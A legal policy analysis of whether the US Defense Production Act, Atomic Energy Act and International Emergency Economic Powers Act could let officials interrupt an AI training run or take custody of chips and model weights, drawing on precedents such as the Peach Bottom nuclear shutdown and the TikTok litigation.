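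The president then set the price, based on the property's value at the time of the taking. An owner who thought the price was too low received 75 per cent of it promptly and had three years to sue for the rest. If a president had valued 100,000 chips at $3 billion, the owner could have collected $2.25 billion while the lawsuit went on. Once the government no longer needed the property, the owner could buy it back at a fair price.

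Title II expired on 30 June 1953. Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress kept only three of the Act's seven titles that year, and also gave up the powers over wages and prices, labour disputes, and consumer and property loans. The war was nearly over, and President Eisenhower wanted to end wage and price controls. The requisition power seems to have lapsed as part of this general rollback of wartime economic controls, and Congress has not restored it to the Act.

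A priority order can sometimes have much the same effect, as it did in the case of the masks. But the Commerce rules let a company refuse a priority order for goods it keeps only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A developer that owns its chips and has never sold any could cite this exception, but a chip manufacturer or cloud company could not, because it sells chips or computing time.

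Even if Congress revived Title II word for word, it would not fit every AI emergency. Title II required the president to find that the country needed to use the property. That would cover chips for a military computing project, but it would less clearly cover chips that officials wanted to lock in a warehouse. A new law for AI would need to explicitly allow officials to also take hardware to keep it out of use.

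### Using allocation orders to stop a training run

LawAI finds legally dubious the argument, made by some critics of federal AI policy, that the Act is about production and cannot be used to restrict anything. There is precedent for restriction. In November 1951 the National Production Authority, which managed scarce materials during the Korean War, banned the manufacture of colour television sets for general sale, and it did not fully lift the ban until 1953. In wartime, directing copper or engineers to one use often means forbidding another. The government had closed gold mines in 1942, for example, to free miners and equipment.

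In April 2020, during the pandemic, Trump told the Federal Emergency Management Agency to use the allocation power in section 101 to keep masks and gloves in the country. The agency barred most exports of the listed items without its approval, and customs officers held shipments while it decided whether to release them or buy them for domestic use. LawAI overlooks this episode when it writes that nobody has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

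Officials stopped colour television production and restricted mask exports because of shortages, not because televisions were dangerous or masks would have been less useful abroad. To stop a training run in the same way, they would need another use for the chips.

Suppose a developer is training a model on 100,000 chips and has twenty days to go. Officials have seen early test results and fear the finished model will be able to attack power stations. The government could also use a lot of computing power to run existing AI models that search for weaknesses in power companies' software, so engineers can fix them before anyone attacks.

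The executive order that assigns the Act's powers would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to first certify in writing that this search is necessary or appropriate for the national defence. Commerce would draw up a plan explaining the shortage of computing capacity. It would then issue a directive ordering the developer to switch 90,000 of its chips to the search for six months. The remaining 10,000 would need 200 days to finish the run, assuming they worked as efficiently in a smaller group. In practice, the developer would probably save a checkpoint and stop the run.

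LawAI describes a broader version of this idea, in which Commerce could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or order companies that did not to prioritize work that did not involve dangerous models. This would create a partial licensing system without a licensing law. LawAI calls it an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act and thinks it is unlikely.

If the government really needed the chips to protect the grid, and ending the training run were a side effect, a court would have a fair chance of upholding the order in the example. Section 101 lets the president decide what is necessary or appropriate, and judges are usually reluctant to second-guess such a decision.

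The developer would reply that the government's stated need for the chips was a pretext. Emails showing that officials decided to stop the run before looking for another use for the chips would be very damaging to the government's case. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court refused to let the government add a citizenship question to the census because its stated reason appeared contrived. A judge could reject an invented need for chips for the same reason.

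The developer could also cite the Commerce rules, which allow allocation only when priority orders cannot meet defence needs or would severely disrupt the normal economy. Here the government could probably buy the computing it wanted with a priority order, which would put it ahead of a cloud company's other customers. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 90,000 chips would cost about $6.5 million a day. Under the rules, officials should also spread allocation orders fairly among suppliers and should not make anyone give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. An order that took most of one developer's chips and left its competitors alone would be hard to defend under that standard. Commerce could change its rules, but perhaps not within twenty days.

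Officials with no other use for the chips might direct the developer to leave them idle. They could argue that switching off the chips protects critical infrastructure, and that the Commerce rules allow directives that forbid a use. But allocating something ordinarily means assigning it to someone or to some purpose, so it is a stretch to call a ban on all use an allocation. Because the Supreme Court requires clear authorisation on major questions, a court would probably reject this reading.

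Even a lawful order might not end the training for good. It would control the chips but leave the developer with its checkpoints, so the developer could rent other chips and carry on. To prevent this, Commerce would have to send similar orders to the main cloud companies. At some point it would be controlling the general distribution of chips, which section 101(b) allows only if the president makes two findings, neither of which concerns whether a model is dangerous. He must find that the material is scarce and essential to the national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market.

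The Act could therefore be used to interrupt a training run when the government has a real and urgent need for computing power. It provides weak authority to stop a run that officials consider dangerous but whose chips they do not need.

### The Act and AI companies since 2023

The federal government first used the Act to regulate AI models in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop powerful models. The reports had to cover their training runs, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement applied to most models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.

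The order did not say which part of the Act it relied on, but LawAI concludes that it was mainly section 705. Commerce was collecting reports by late January 2024. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, including on large runs that a company planned to start within six months. Officials could have learned about a run before it began, but the reporting duty gave them no power to stop it.

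Mehra argues that Biden exceeded his authority. Earlier presidents had generally used the Act to increase production, build up stockpiles or distribute physical goods, whereas the AI order collected information about harms that had mostly not happened. It also cited worries such as discrimination and job losses, which have no direct connection to national defence. Mehra reads the Act just as strictly in other cases, objecting to Trump's order to keep meat-packing plants open during the pandemic and Biden's use of the Act to relieve a shortage of baby formula.

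This criticism is partly persuasive, since a report on job losses is hard to connect to military supply. But section 705 expressly allows studies of industry, and officials could reasonably want to know which companies can train the most capable models and how well they guard those models. LawAI regards the reporting duty as legally defensible but unusual. Commerce had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys, while the AI order required companies to keep reporting indefinitely.

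No court settled the question. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had completed its rule. The revocation did not change section 705, so a later president could try to impose a similar duty while the section remains in force.

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to force Anthropic to remove restrictions on its AI model, Claude, according to a public statement by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated Anthropic as a danger to it. The Pentagon applied the label but did not test whether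 the Act could force Anthropic to remove the restrictions.

The government could have had difficulty enforcing such an order. The Commerce rules let a company refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell a version of Claude without those restrictions. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model under a different contract, and it is unclear which side would have won. The dispute shows that a government may use emergency powers against a developer's own safety rules. A law that let officials take custody of a model to prevent harm would need to specify whether they could also use the model.

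### Expiry on 11 December 2026

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has let it lapse more than once. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950 and two recent lapses, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. The first lapse spanned the whole Gulf War. Mehra notes that President George H. W. Bush replaced some of the lapsed powers with an executive order. That order relied partly on the Selective Service Act, the law Truman had chosen not to use against the steel companies.

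After the lapse in 2025, Congress extended the Act to 30 January 2026 and then to 30 September. A single sentence in a stopgap spending bill, which Trump signed on 2 September, moved the date to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). No further extension had appeared in the news by 5 December, so a directive issued to an AI developer that day would have relied on powers due to expire within a week.

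A few provisions do not expire, including the liability shield and the provision on voluntary agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The powers to issue priority orders, allocate facilities and demand information do expire. If Congress let the rest of the Act lapse, developers could still agree to a pause with antitrust protection, but the president could not use the Act to redirect their chips.

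A longer renewal is possible. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would extend the Act's expiry date by five years and make other changes. A House committee approved an amended version in April. In June, Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio proposed adding the text to the annual defence bill. Davidson's (2026) *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* would use the vacant Title II, which once let presidents requisition property, for the power to expand industrial capacity.

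## The Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act lets officials take dangerous material away from a private company to keep anyone from using it, a power the Defense Production Act does not give them. Congress passed the first version in 1946 and made the federal government the sole owner of the country's plutonium and enriched uranium. A new Act in 1954 let companies build and run reactors under licence, but they could not own the fuel until 1964.

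The Act classifies plutonium and enriched uranium as special nuclear material. A company needs a licence to hold this material and must account for it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over civilian licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975 and now exercises most of the Act's emergency powers over private companies.

### Taking the material back

Section 108, headed *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency* in the U.S. Code, applies only after Congress has declared war or a national emergency. The NRC may then suspend any licence if it judges this necessary to the common defence and security. It may also recapture special nuclear material, order the operation of a licensed plant, and send people in to do either. It can use these powers even if the company has broken no rule, for example to remove the fuel from a well-run reactor as an invading army approaches.

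Section 108 requires Congress to declare a war or national emergency, so a presidential declaration would not be enough. Congress last declared war in 1942, twelve years before section 108 existed, and has since left emergency declarations to presidents. The NRC therefore seems never to have been able to use this power. Congress can act quickly when its members agree, as when it declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor, but a disputed forecast about a partly trained AI model would probably not produce such agreement.

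The NRC can act under section 186 without Congress. It may revoke a company's licence if the application contained a false statement, if the company breached the licence or the NRC's rules, or if newly discovered facts would have justified refusing the licence. The usual notice rules apply. Once it has revoked the licence, the NRC may "immediately retake possession" of all the company's special nuclear material.

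Section 186 also has an exception for cases that the NRC finds to be "of extreme importance" to national defence and security or to public health and safety. The NRC may then recapture the material, or enter the plant and run it, before any of the procedures in the Administrative Procedure Act, including court review. The exception does not expressly say whether the NRC must revoke the licence first. Requiring this would make little sense, though, since revocation is one of the procedures that the exception lets the NRC postpone.

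The general rule in section 186 lets the NRC retake special nuclear material after it revokes a licence. The NRC's regulation on that material also lets it do so after it suspends or modifies a licence. An owner could argue that the NRC cannot extend by regulation a seizure power that Congress tied to revocation. A drafter who wants officials to be able to take custody of model weights during a temporary suspension should therefore say so in the statute.

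Shutting a plant can also cause harm, for instance by leaving a city short of electricity. Section 188 therefore lets the NRC take possession of a plant whose licence it has revoked, if the public still needs the plant, and have it operated for as long as necessary or until a new licence takes effect. The NRC must first consult the state or federal agency that regulates the plant's business. The official text printed in March 2026 still contains this power and the recapture power in section 186.

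The Act's compensation rules differ by section. Section 108 requires just compensation for any damage caused by recapturing material or operating a plant, but does not mention losses from a suspended licence. Sections 186 and 188 require payment for the use of the plant, and section 189 gives the owner a right to a hearing on the amount. Section 186 does not require payment for recaptured material.

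This omission made sense when the government owned the fuel, because an owner does not pay to get its own property back. Until 1959, section 108 allowed the government to recapture only material it had distributed. A company that has bought its fuel could now claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment, and the government would probably reply that it had taken the fuel to end a danger. Companies have always bought their AI chips, so an AI statute modelled on section 186 would raise this dispute from the start.

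### Orders that take effect at once

The NRC can also stop a dangerous activity without removing the material. Under 10 CFR 2.202, it may suspend a licence or take other action by serving an order that describes violations or "potentially hazardous conditions". The recipient normally has twenty days to answer under oath and demand a hearing, and can usually challenge the order before it takes effect.

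The NRC may make an order effective immediately if it states its reasons and finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that the company broke the rules wilfully. The danger can come from outside the plant. An order published in October 2002 took effect at once because of concerns about the common defence and security. The provision on wilful violations could be just as useful for AI, because it could let a regulator halt a deliberately concealed run without first proving that the model was dangerous.

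A company that wants to resume work before the full hearing must file a motion to set aside the order's immediate effect. It must argue that the order, or the decision to enforce it at once, rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" rather than adequate evidence, and attach sworn statements or other evidence. The NRC's staff then has five days to respond in writing. The presiding officer, who acts as the judge, may hear witnesses, but neither side can use subpoenas or demand the other's documents for this motion.

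The NRC divided the burden of proof between the company and the NRC staff (Federal Register, 2015). The company has to bring the challenge and present evidence that the order lacks adequate support. The staff then has to persuade the presiding officer that the evidence for the order is adequate. This division is sensible because the company knows its own plant best but should not have to prove that it is harmless.

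The presiding officer may not suspend the order at any time, including while considering the motion. If the company loses, the ruling becomes the NRC's final decision on whether the order takes effect immediately, and the company can ask a federal appeals court for a stay. If the company wins, the ruling has no effect until the commissioners have considered it, so the company must wait to reopen.

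The NRC added the motion in 1992. When it proposed the change, it argued that an accelerated hearing struck a proper balance between private and public interests. But the rule requires only that the hearing and the ruling on the motion be expeditious, and it sets no deadline. A reactor's owner can survive a delay of a few weeks because a reactor can run for decades, but an AI developer might lose much of the value of a training run in that time. This is a good reason to give AI regulators a fixed deadline, like the five days the surface-mining law allows for a ruling on temporary relief.

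### The Peach Bottom shutdown

On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a tip that control room operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in southern Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. An investigator interviewed people throughout the following weekend, and those interviews established an immediate safety concern, according to an internal NRC memo. On 31 March the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Unit 2 was already off for refuelling and had to stay off.

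The NRC found that staff had slept or been inattentive at various times over at least five months, especially on the night shift, and that managers knew or should have known. The NRC's executive director, Victor Stello, wrote that the agency lacked "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. He concluded that continued operation was "an immediate threat to the public health and safety" (quoted in Lochbaum, 2018, *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*).

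Stello did not have to show that an accident was about to happen. The company later drew a list of nine problems from the order, and all nine concerned staff conduct, management or quality control rather than faults in a reactor. An AI regulator could use the same reasoning, because it is easier to prove that a developer's staff ignored alarms for months than to prove what a half-trained model will be able to do.

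The weakness of this standard is that companies may not know when they are about to fall below it. In 1987 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had no guidelines on how serious a plant's problems had to be to warrant a shutdown. In 2007 security guards at Peach Bottom were also found asleep, but the NRC neither closed the plant nor fined anyone. Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sees no good reason for the difference in treatment. A reactor operator asleep at the controls is arguably a more immediate danger than a guard asleep in a waiting room, but the NRC could have avoided some of the criticism by publishing its criteria.

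The order came quickly only because officials already knew the plant well. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) says that an NRC inspector had seen an operator apparently asleep in June 1985, and that a review in June 1986 had criticised the plant's management. The GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) counted eight notices of violation between 1970 and 1987 and $485,000 in penalties. An AI agency that received a similar tip about a developer it had never inspected would have much less evidence to act on.

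The order had no end date. To reopen the plant, the company had to explain how it would follow the rules while the reactors were off, and then submit a detailed plan for running them safely. It submitted its first plan in August 1987. In October the NRC objected that this plan did not address the company's failure to find and correct its own problems. The company reorganised its nuclear business, its chairman and its president retired, and the NRC accepted a revised plan in October 1988. Inspectors then checked whether the company had carried out the plan.

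In the spring of 1989 the commissioners voted 3–0 to lift the order, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC's *Modification of Requirements of Order* (1989) at first allowed Unit 2 to run at up to 35 per cent of its capacity, so the company could show that its changes worked in practice. By Lochbaum's dates, Unit 2 stayed shut for almost 26 months after the order and Unit 3 for more than 32.

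The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times, including plant modifications, replacement electricity and its share of a $1.25 million fine. The fine was then the largest in the NRC's history. The company told the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) that it would not charge customers for replacement power if the NRC's order was the sole cause of the outage.

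The NRC had no general criteria for deciding when a closed plant could restart. GAO considered the NRC's actions at Peach Bottom reasonable but recommended that it adopt criteria that included an approved plan to correct the problems, inspections, an independent review of the NRC's own work, and a chance for the public to take part. The NRC adopted restart guidelines in March 1990, three years after the order.

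An AI statute should settle this question in advance, because suspending a training run for 26 months would effectively cancel it. The gradual restart may be the most useful part of the precedent. A regulator could let a suspended run continue for a fixed amount of computation and then require new tests, or let a small group use a model before the developer reopened it to the public.

### Information that is secret from the start

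The Act controls knowledge as well as material. It defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. The definition does not depend on who created the data. A physicist who worked out a bomb design alone, from library books, would have produced Restricted Data without seeing a government document. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an entry in a university encyclopedia of free speech, describes such information as "born secret".

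The government tested this idea in court in 1979, in its case against *The Progressive* over the hydrogen bomb article. The author, freelance writer Howard Morland, said all his information came from unclassified sources. In February an editor sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

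Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication the next day and granted a longer injunction on 26 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), he accepted that some of the information was already public, but found that the article also contained vital concepts that were not. He feared that it could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists.

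Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct the error. Wrongly allowing publication could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". People who want to halt AI development often reason in the same way. But under this test, a sufficiently terrible disaster would outweigh almost any freedom, however unlikely the disaster was.

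The Atomic Energy Act also helped the government. Warren distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers partly because the Act specifically prohibited disclosing Restricted Data, though he added that he would have granted the injunction without it. The Act uses the word "communicate", and James Goodale argued in the New York Law Journal that national security laws usually distinguish communicating from publishing. Warren decided that the Act's wording covered publishing in a magazine. A law meant to stop a developer from posting weights online should explicitly prohibit publishing them.

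The injunction did not keep the information secret. Physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the design. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the design in a letter to another senator. On 16 September the *Madison Press Connection* published that letter in full, according to *The Progressive*'s *Wrestling with Leviathan*. *Time* put the newspaper's circulation at 11,398.

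The government gave up the case, an appeals court lifted the injunction on 28 September, and the magazine ran Morland's article in November. No higher court ever decided whether information can be born secret. The injunction had covered only the magazine and the people connected with it, so Hansen and the newspapers were free to publish until the government went to court against them too. An order to a developer would likewise not bind anyone else who already had the weights.

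Mark and Scher nevertheless see the Act as a model for classifying dangerous AI research. They suggest that nuclear secrecy may have helped limit the spread of the bomb, since only nine countries are confirmed to have nuclear weapons and no terrorist group is publicly known to have one. They also give an example from 1940, before the Act, when physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

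Secrecy is probably only part of the reason nuclear weapons have not spread further, however. A country that knows how to design a bomb still has to make or buy plutonium or enriched uranium, which is slow, expensive and hard to hide. Someone who learns a better training method can use it on chips that are already running. Controls on AI would therefore have to rely more on secrecy, in a field where researchers have published openly for decades.

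A narrower law that required companies to protect a short list of dangerous methods might be workable, because it would partly reinforce what they already do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which lists the born secret doctrine among the precedents worth studying, notes that companies increasingly keep their most valuable methods to themselves for commercial reasons. Making all advanced AI research secret from the moment of discovery would be very hard to enforce and would face the First Amendment problems that Warren struggled with.

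### Does the comparison hold?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from comparing AI with nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, and owes much of its development to private companies. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a fair defence of the research, but a legislator copying a section of the Act still needs to know whether it would work for AI.

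The recapture power depends on nuclear material being scarce and impossible to duplicate. When officials remove plutonium from a plant, the plant no longer has it. Officials know from licensing and accounting rules who should have the material and how much. The government owned all of it at first, so it could set these conditions before any company had property to defend.

Several proposals in Hatz's review treat advanced chips as equivalent to this material. Chips resemble it in one way, since a company that loses them cannot use them. But companies have bought them by the million, and American law does not require a licence to own one. A developer whose chips had been removed could also rent others. Recapture would work much better if Congress first required large owners to register their chips and report sales, and required cloud companies to check whether a customer was under a suspension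 order.

Congress could not easily recreate the government's original ownership, because it would have to pay for the chips. It could get some of the same control by contract. For example, a lease for a data centre on federal land could give officials the right to enter the facility and shut it down in an emergency.

Recapture works least well for weights, because a developer may have another copy. A licence could require the developer to keep the weights on named machines and log every copy, much as a nuclear licence holder accounts for its material. Officials would then at least know which machines to guard. This could work for a model that had never left the developer's systems, but not for one already leaked or published.

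The NRC's procedure for immediately effective orders would transfer to AI with few changes, because it does not depend on nuclear physics. The rule covers any person within the NRC's jurisdiction, whether or not they hold a licence. Congress could give an AI agency authority over everyone who trains a model above a certain size. The agency would still need inspectors who knew the developers well enough to judge a tip within a week.

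The "reasonable assurance" standard would be harder to apply to AI. The NRC could compare Peach Bottom with other plants and with detailed rules on how operators should behave. AI developers have no rulebook as old or as detailed. Until one exists, an agency's orders would be easier to defend if they were based on specific failures, such as disabled monitoring or a false report, rather than on a general loss of confidence in a company.

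A data centre may run a hospital's records on the same site as a dangerous model. With a power like the one in section 188 to operate a plant, officials could switch off the model and keep the rest of the data centre working, so the hospital would not lose its records. They would need to find qualified people to run the site, and the owner would receive payment for its use.

Section 108 lets officials act against a company that has done nothing wrong, and it requires the government to pay for damage caused by taking the material or running the plant. An AI law could do the same, even if it used a faster trigger. An AI developer might obey every rule and still produce a model that a foreign government was about to steal. Officials would need to secure the weights at once, and a promise of payment would give the company less reason to resist.

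## The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Under the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1977), or IEEPA, the president can declare an emergency alone and issue orders the same day, whereas officials cannot use section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act until Congress declares a war or an emergency. IEEPA orders can cover almost any kind of property, presumably including chips, model weights and computing contracts. But IEEPA deals with foreign threats and foreign interests in property, and a dangerous training run at an American company may involve neither.

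Congress wrote IEEPA to narrow the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which originally controlled commerce with wartime enemies. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt cited the 1917 act to close every bank in the country, and Congress then extended it to peacetime emergencies and to transactions inside the United States. In the 1970s congressional committees discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than forty years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2024). Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act in 1976 and IEEPA a year later. IEEPA left out the peacetime power over purely domestic transactions, the power an official would most want for stopping a training run.

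### From declaration to order

The president must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to American security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. A foreign government's plan to steal model weights would qualify. The risk that an American company will lose control of its own model might not, unless the president could also point to a foreign threat, such as criminals abroad who were ready to exploit it. Judges rarely second-guess such findings, so this requirement probably constrains the president less than its wording suggests.

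The president then declares a national emergency over that threat, sends the proclamation to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains. IEEPA requires a new declaration for each new threat, but presidents can often base a new order on an existing declaration. When Trump acted against the video app TikTok in August 2020, he relied on an emergency he had declared in May 2019 over foreign technology in communications networks.

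To use the act on AI, a president might start with the emergency over foreign cyberattacks that Barack Obama declared in 2015. LawAI notes that the Biden administration relied on that emergency in January 2024, when it proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those whose training runs could produce a model useful for cyberattacks. Trump revoked Biden's AI order but renewed the cyber emergency in March 2026.

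After the declaration, the president can forbid anyone under American jurisdiction to use, sell or transfer property in which a foreign country or foreign national "has any interest". He can also demand company records and sworn reports about such property. Courts have read "interest" broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the Treasury keep the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, frozen while the charity's lawsuit continued. The court reasoned that the interest depended on who benefited from the property, and the charity was raising money for people abroad.

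Anyone who wilfully disobeys an IEEPA order faces up to twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine. The civil penalty can reach $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so for a $2 billion computing contract it could be $4 billion. The maximum fine under the Defense Production Act is $10,000. Both laws shield companies from lawsuits for complying.

Presidents have already used the Act to restrict AI development in China. In August 2023 Biden declared an emergency over American investment in sensitive technologies there. A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese AI developers, including some whose models took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. The rule could cut off American money to a Chinese developer, but it did not allow the US government to order the developer to stop a training run.

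### Freezing property and owning it

Blocking property under IEEPA means freezing it. The owner keeps legal title but cannot use, move or sell the property without a licence, usually from the Treasury. In November 1979, after Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage, President Jimmy Carter froze about $12 billion of Iranian government assets. The United States agreed to release most of the assets in January 1981 as part of the deal that freed the hostages.

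American companies with claims against Iran had persuaded courts to hold some of its frozen assets for them. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA let the president cancel those holds and order the assets transferred. The government can therefore direct where frozen property goes without owning it.

Freezing property also costs the government much less than requisitioning it, because courts have generally refused to treat a freeze, even one lasting many years, as a taking that requires payment.

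Since 2001 the government has also been able to freeze property during an investigation. The Treasury did this in 2006 to KindHearts, an Ohio charity it suspected of sending money to Hamas. A federal judge ruled in 2009 that the freeze was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, so the Treasury should have obtained a warrant based on probable cause. He also found that the Treasury had not told the charity enough about the accusations to let it respond. Some other courts have held that freezing is not a seizure, so an AI developer could not be sure of winning the same argument.

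If the developer did challenge an order in court, the government could show the judge classified evidence without letting the developer see it.

The same 2001 law gave the president a narrow power to confiscate property. The president can use it only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals. The property must belong to a foreign person, organisation or country that the president determines planned, authorised, aided or took part in the hostilities or the attack. Title then passes to whatever agency or person the president names, and the government can use or sell the property.

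This power would not cover an American developer's chips, however dangerous its model. It also would not apply to an attack by an AI system acting on its own initiative, because a program is not a foreign national.

### Information, TikTok and model weights

In 1988 Congress barred the president from using IEEPA to stop the import or export of publications, films, photographs and similar materials. It widened this exemption in 1994 to cover "any information or informational materials" in any format, and added compact disks, artworks and news feeds to its list of examples. The president may not regulate such material even indirectly. Another exemption covers personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

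These exemptions defeated Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. He argued that its Chinese owner, ByteDance, could give Americans' personal data to the Chinese government. The Commerce Department ordered app stores to stop offering TikTok from September, and American companies to stop hosting its data and carrying its traffic from November.

Judge Carl Nichols in Washington rejected the government's argument that it was only regulating commercial services. He blocked the app-store ban on 27 September, hours before it was due to begin, because it probably restricted information and personal communications indirectly. Three people who made TikTok videos brought a separate case in Philadelphia. Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked the restrictions due in November, reasoning that the plaintiffs' videos resembled the films and photographs on Congress's list. Biden revoked Trump's order in June 2021,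 before any appeals court had ruled. The law that the Supreme Court upheld in 2025 was a separate statute that Congress had passed in 2024 specifically to deal with TikTok.

Nobody knows whether the exemption covers model weights, and LawAI treats the question as open. A developer would argue that a file of numbers is information in the ordinary sense, and that Congress said format did not matter. Researchers also publish weights so that others can study them. The government would answer that everything on the list is meant for people to read, watch or hear, while weights control what a machine does.

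Treasury regulations would help the government. Under the Treasury's Iran sanctions rules, the exemption does not cover software subject to export controls, or material "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. A half-trained model could not qualify on that reading, but a judge could decide that the Treasury had read the statutory exemption too narrowly.

The Act itself also denies the exemption to some exports that were controlled under a 1979 export law, mainly to protect national security or limit weapons proliferation. Congress has since replaced most of that law, so lawyers could argue about how much of the exclusion still applies.

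Even if weights are exempt, the exemption protects only information that crosses a border, not a training run in Ohio, the chips or an investor's shares. A developer might do better to argue that its model's outputs are exempt. An order cutting off a chatbot's foreign users would stop its answers from reaching them, much as the TikTok ban would have stopped videos. That argument seems fairly strong for a chatbot that explains history, but weaker for an AI agent that customers use to operate other computers.

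### How emergencies last for decades

IEEPA requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before using its powers. He must also report immediately on why the threat qualifies and what he is doing about it, and report again at least every six months. The National Emergencies Act also requires reports on spending. None of these duties delays an order or gives Congress a vote before the order takes effect.

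Annual renewal has not been much of an obstacle either. On 3 November 2026 the president renewed the emergency over Iran that Carter declared in 1979, the oldest still in force. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) justifies the renewal in two sentences, saying that relations "have not yet normalized" and that the United States is still carrying out the 1981 agreements. In September Trump had renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, its 25th annual renewal in a row (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026).

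The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026, most of them under IEEPA. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* put the number in force at 48 early in the year. Trump declared another in August in *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026), so the number in force in December was probably close to fifty. Presidents occasionally miss a renewal deadline, as in 2018, when a late notice meant that a separate emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months, according to the Brennan Center.

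Congress could originally end an emergency by passing a concurrent resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each house and which the president could not veto. The Supreme Court made this unworkable in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha remain in the country after he overstayed a student visa, but the House of Representatives, acting alone, used a power in the immigration law to overrule that decision.

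The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president to sign or veto. A concurrent resolution never goes to the president, so in 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators, even if the other 66 and the whole House vote to end it.

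In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency on the southern border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248 to 181 vote to override him fell 38 votes short. The Brennan Center lists only one emergency that Congress ended by resolution, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023. Biden signed that resolution.

Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urged Congress after the November elections to start limiting these powers. One option is to end an emergency unless Congress votes to approve it, but a president could veto that reform. Meanwhile, a developer facing an IEEPA order would have a better chance in court than in Congress.

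### The tariff ruling of 2026

In 2025 Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on almost every country. He had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, and he relied on the Act's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. At one point the combined rate on most Chinese goods was 145 per cent. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

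Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Act gives the president a long list of specific powers but does not mention tariffs or duties. Congress usually grants the powers to regulate and to tax separately. The listed powers let a president sanction foreigners or control Americans engaged in foreign commerce, while a tariff raises money from American importers. Roberts added that no earlier president had found a tariff power in the Act, which he considered strong evidence that none existed.

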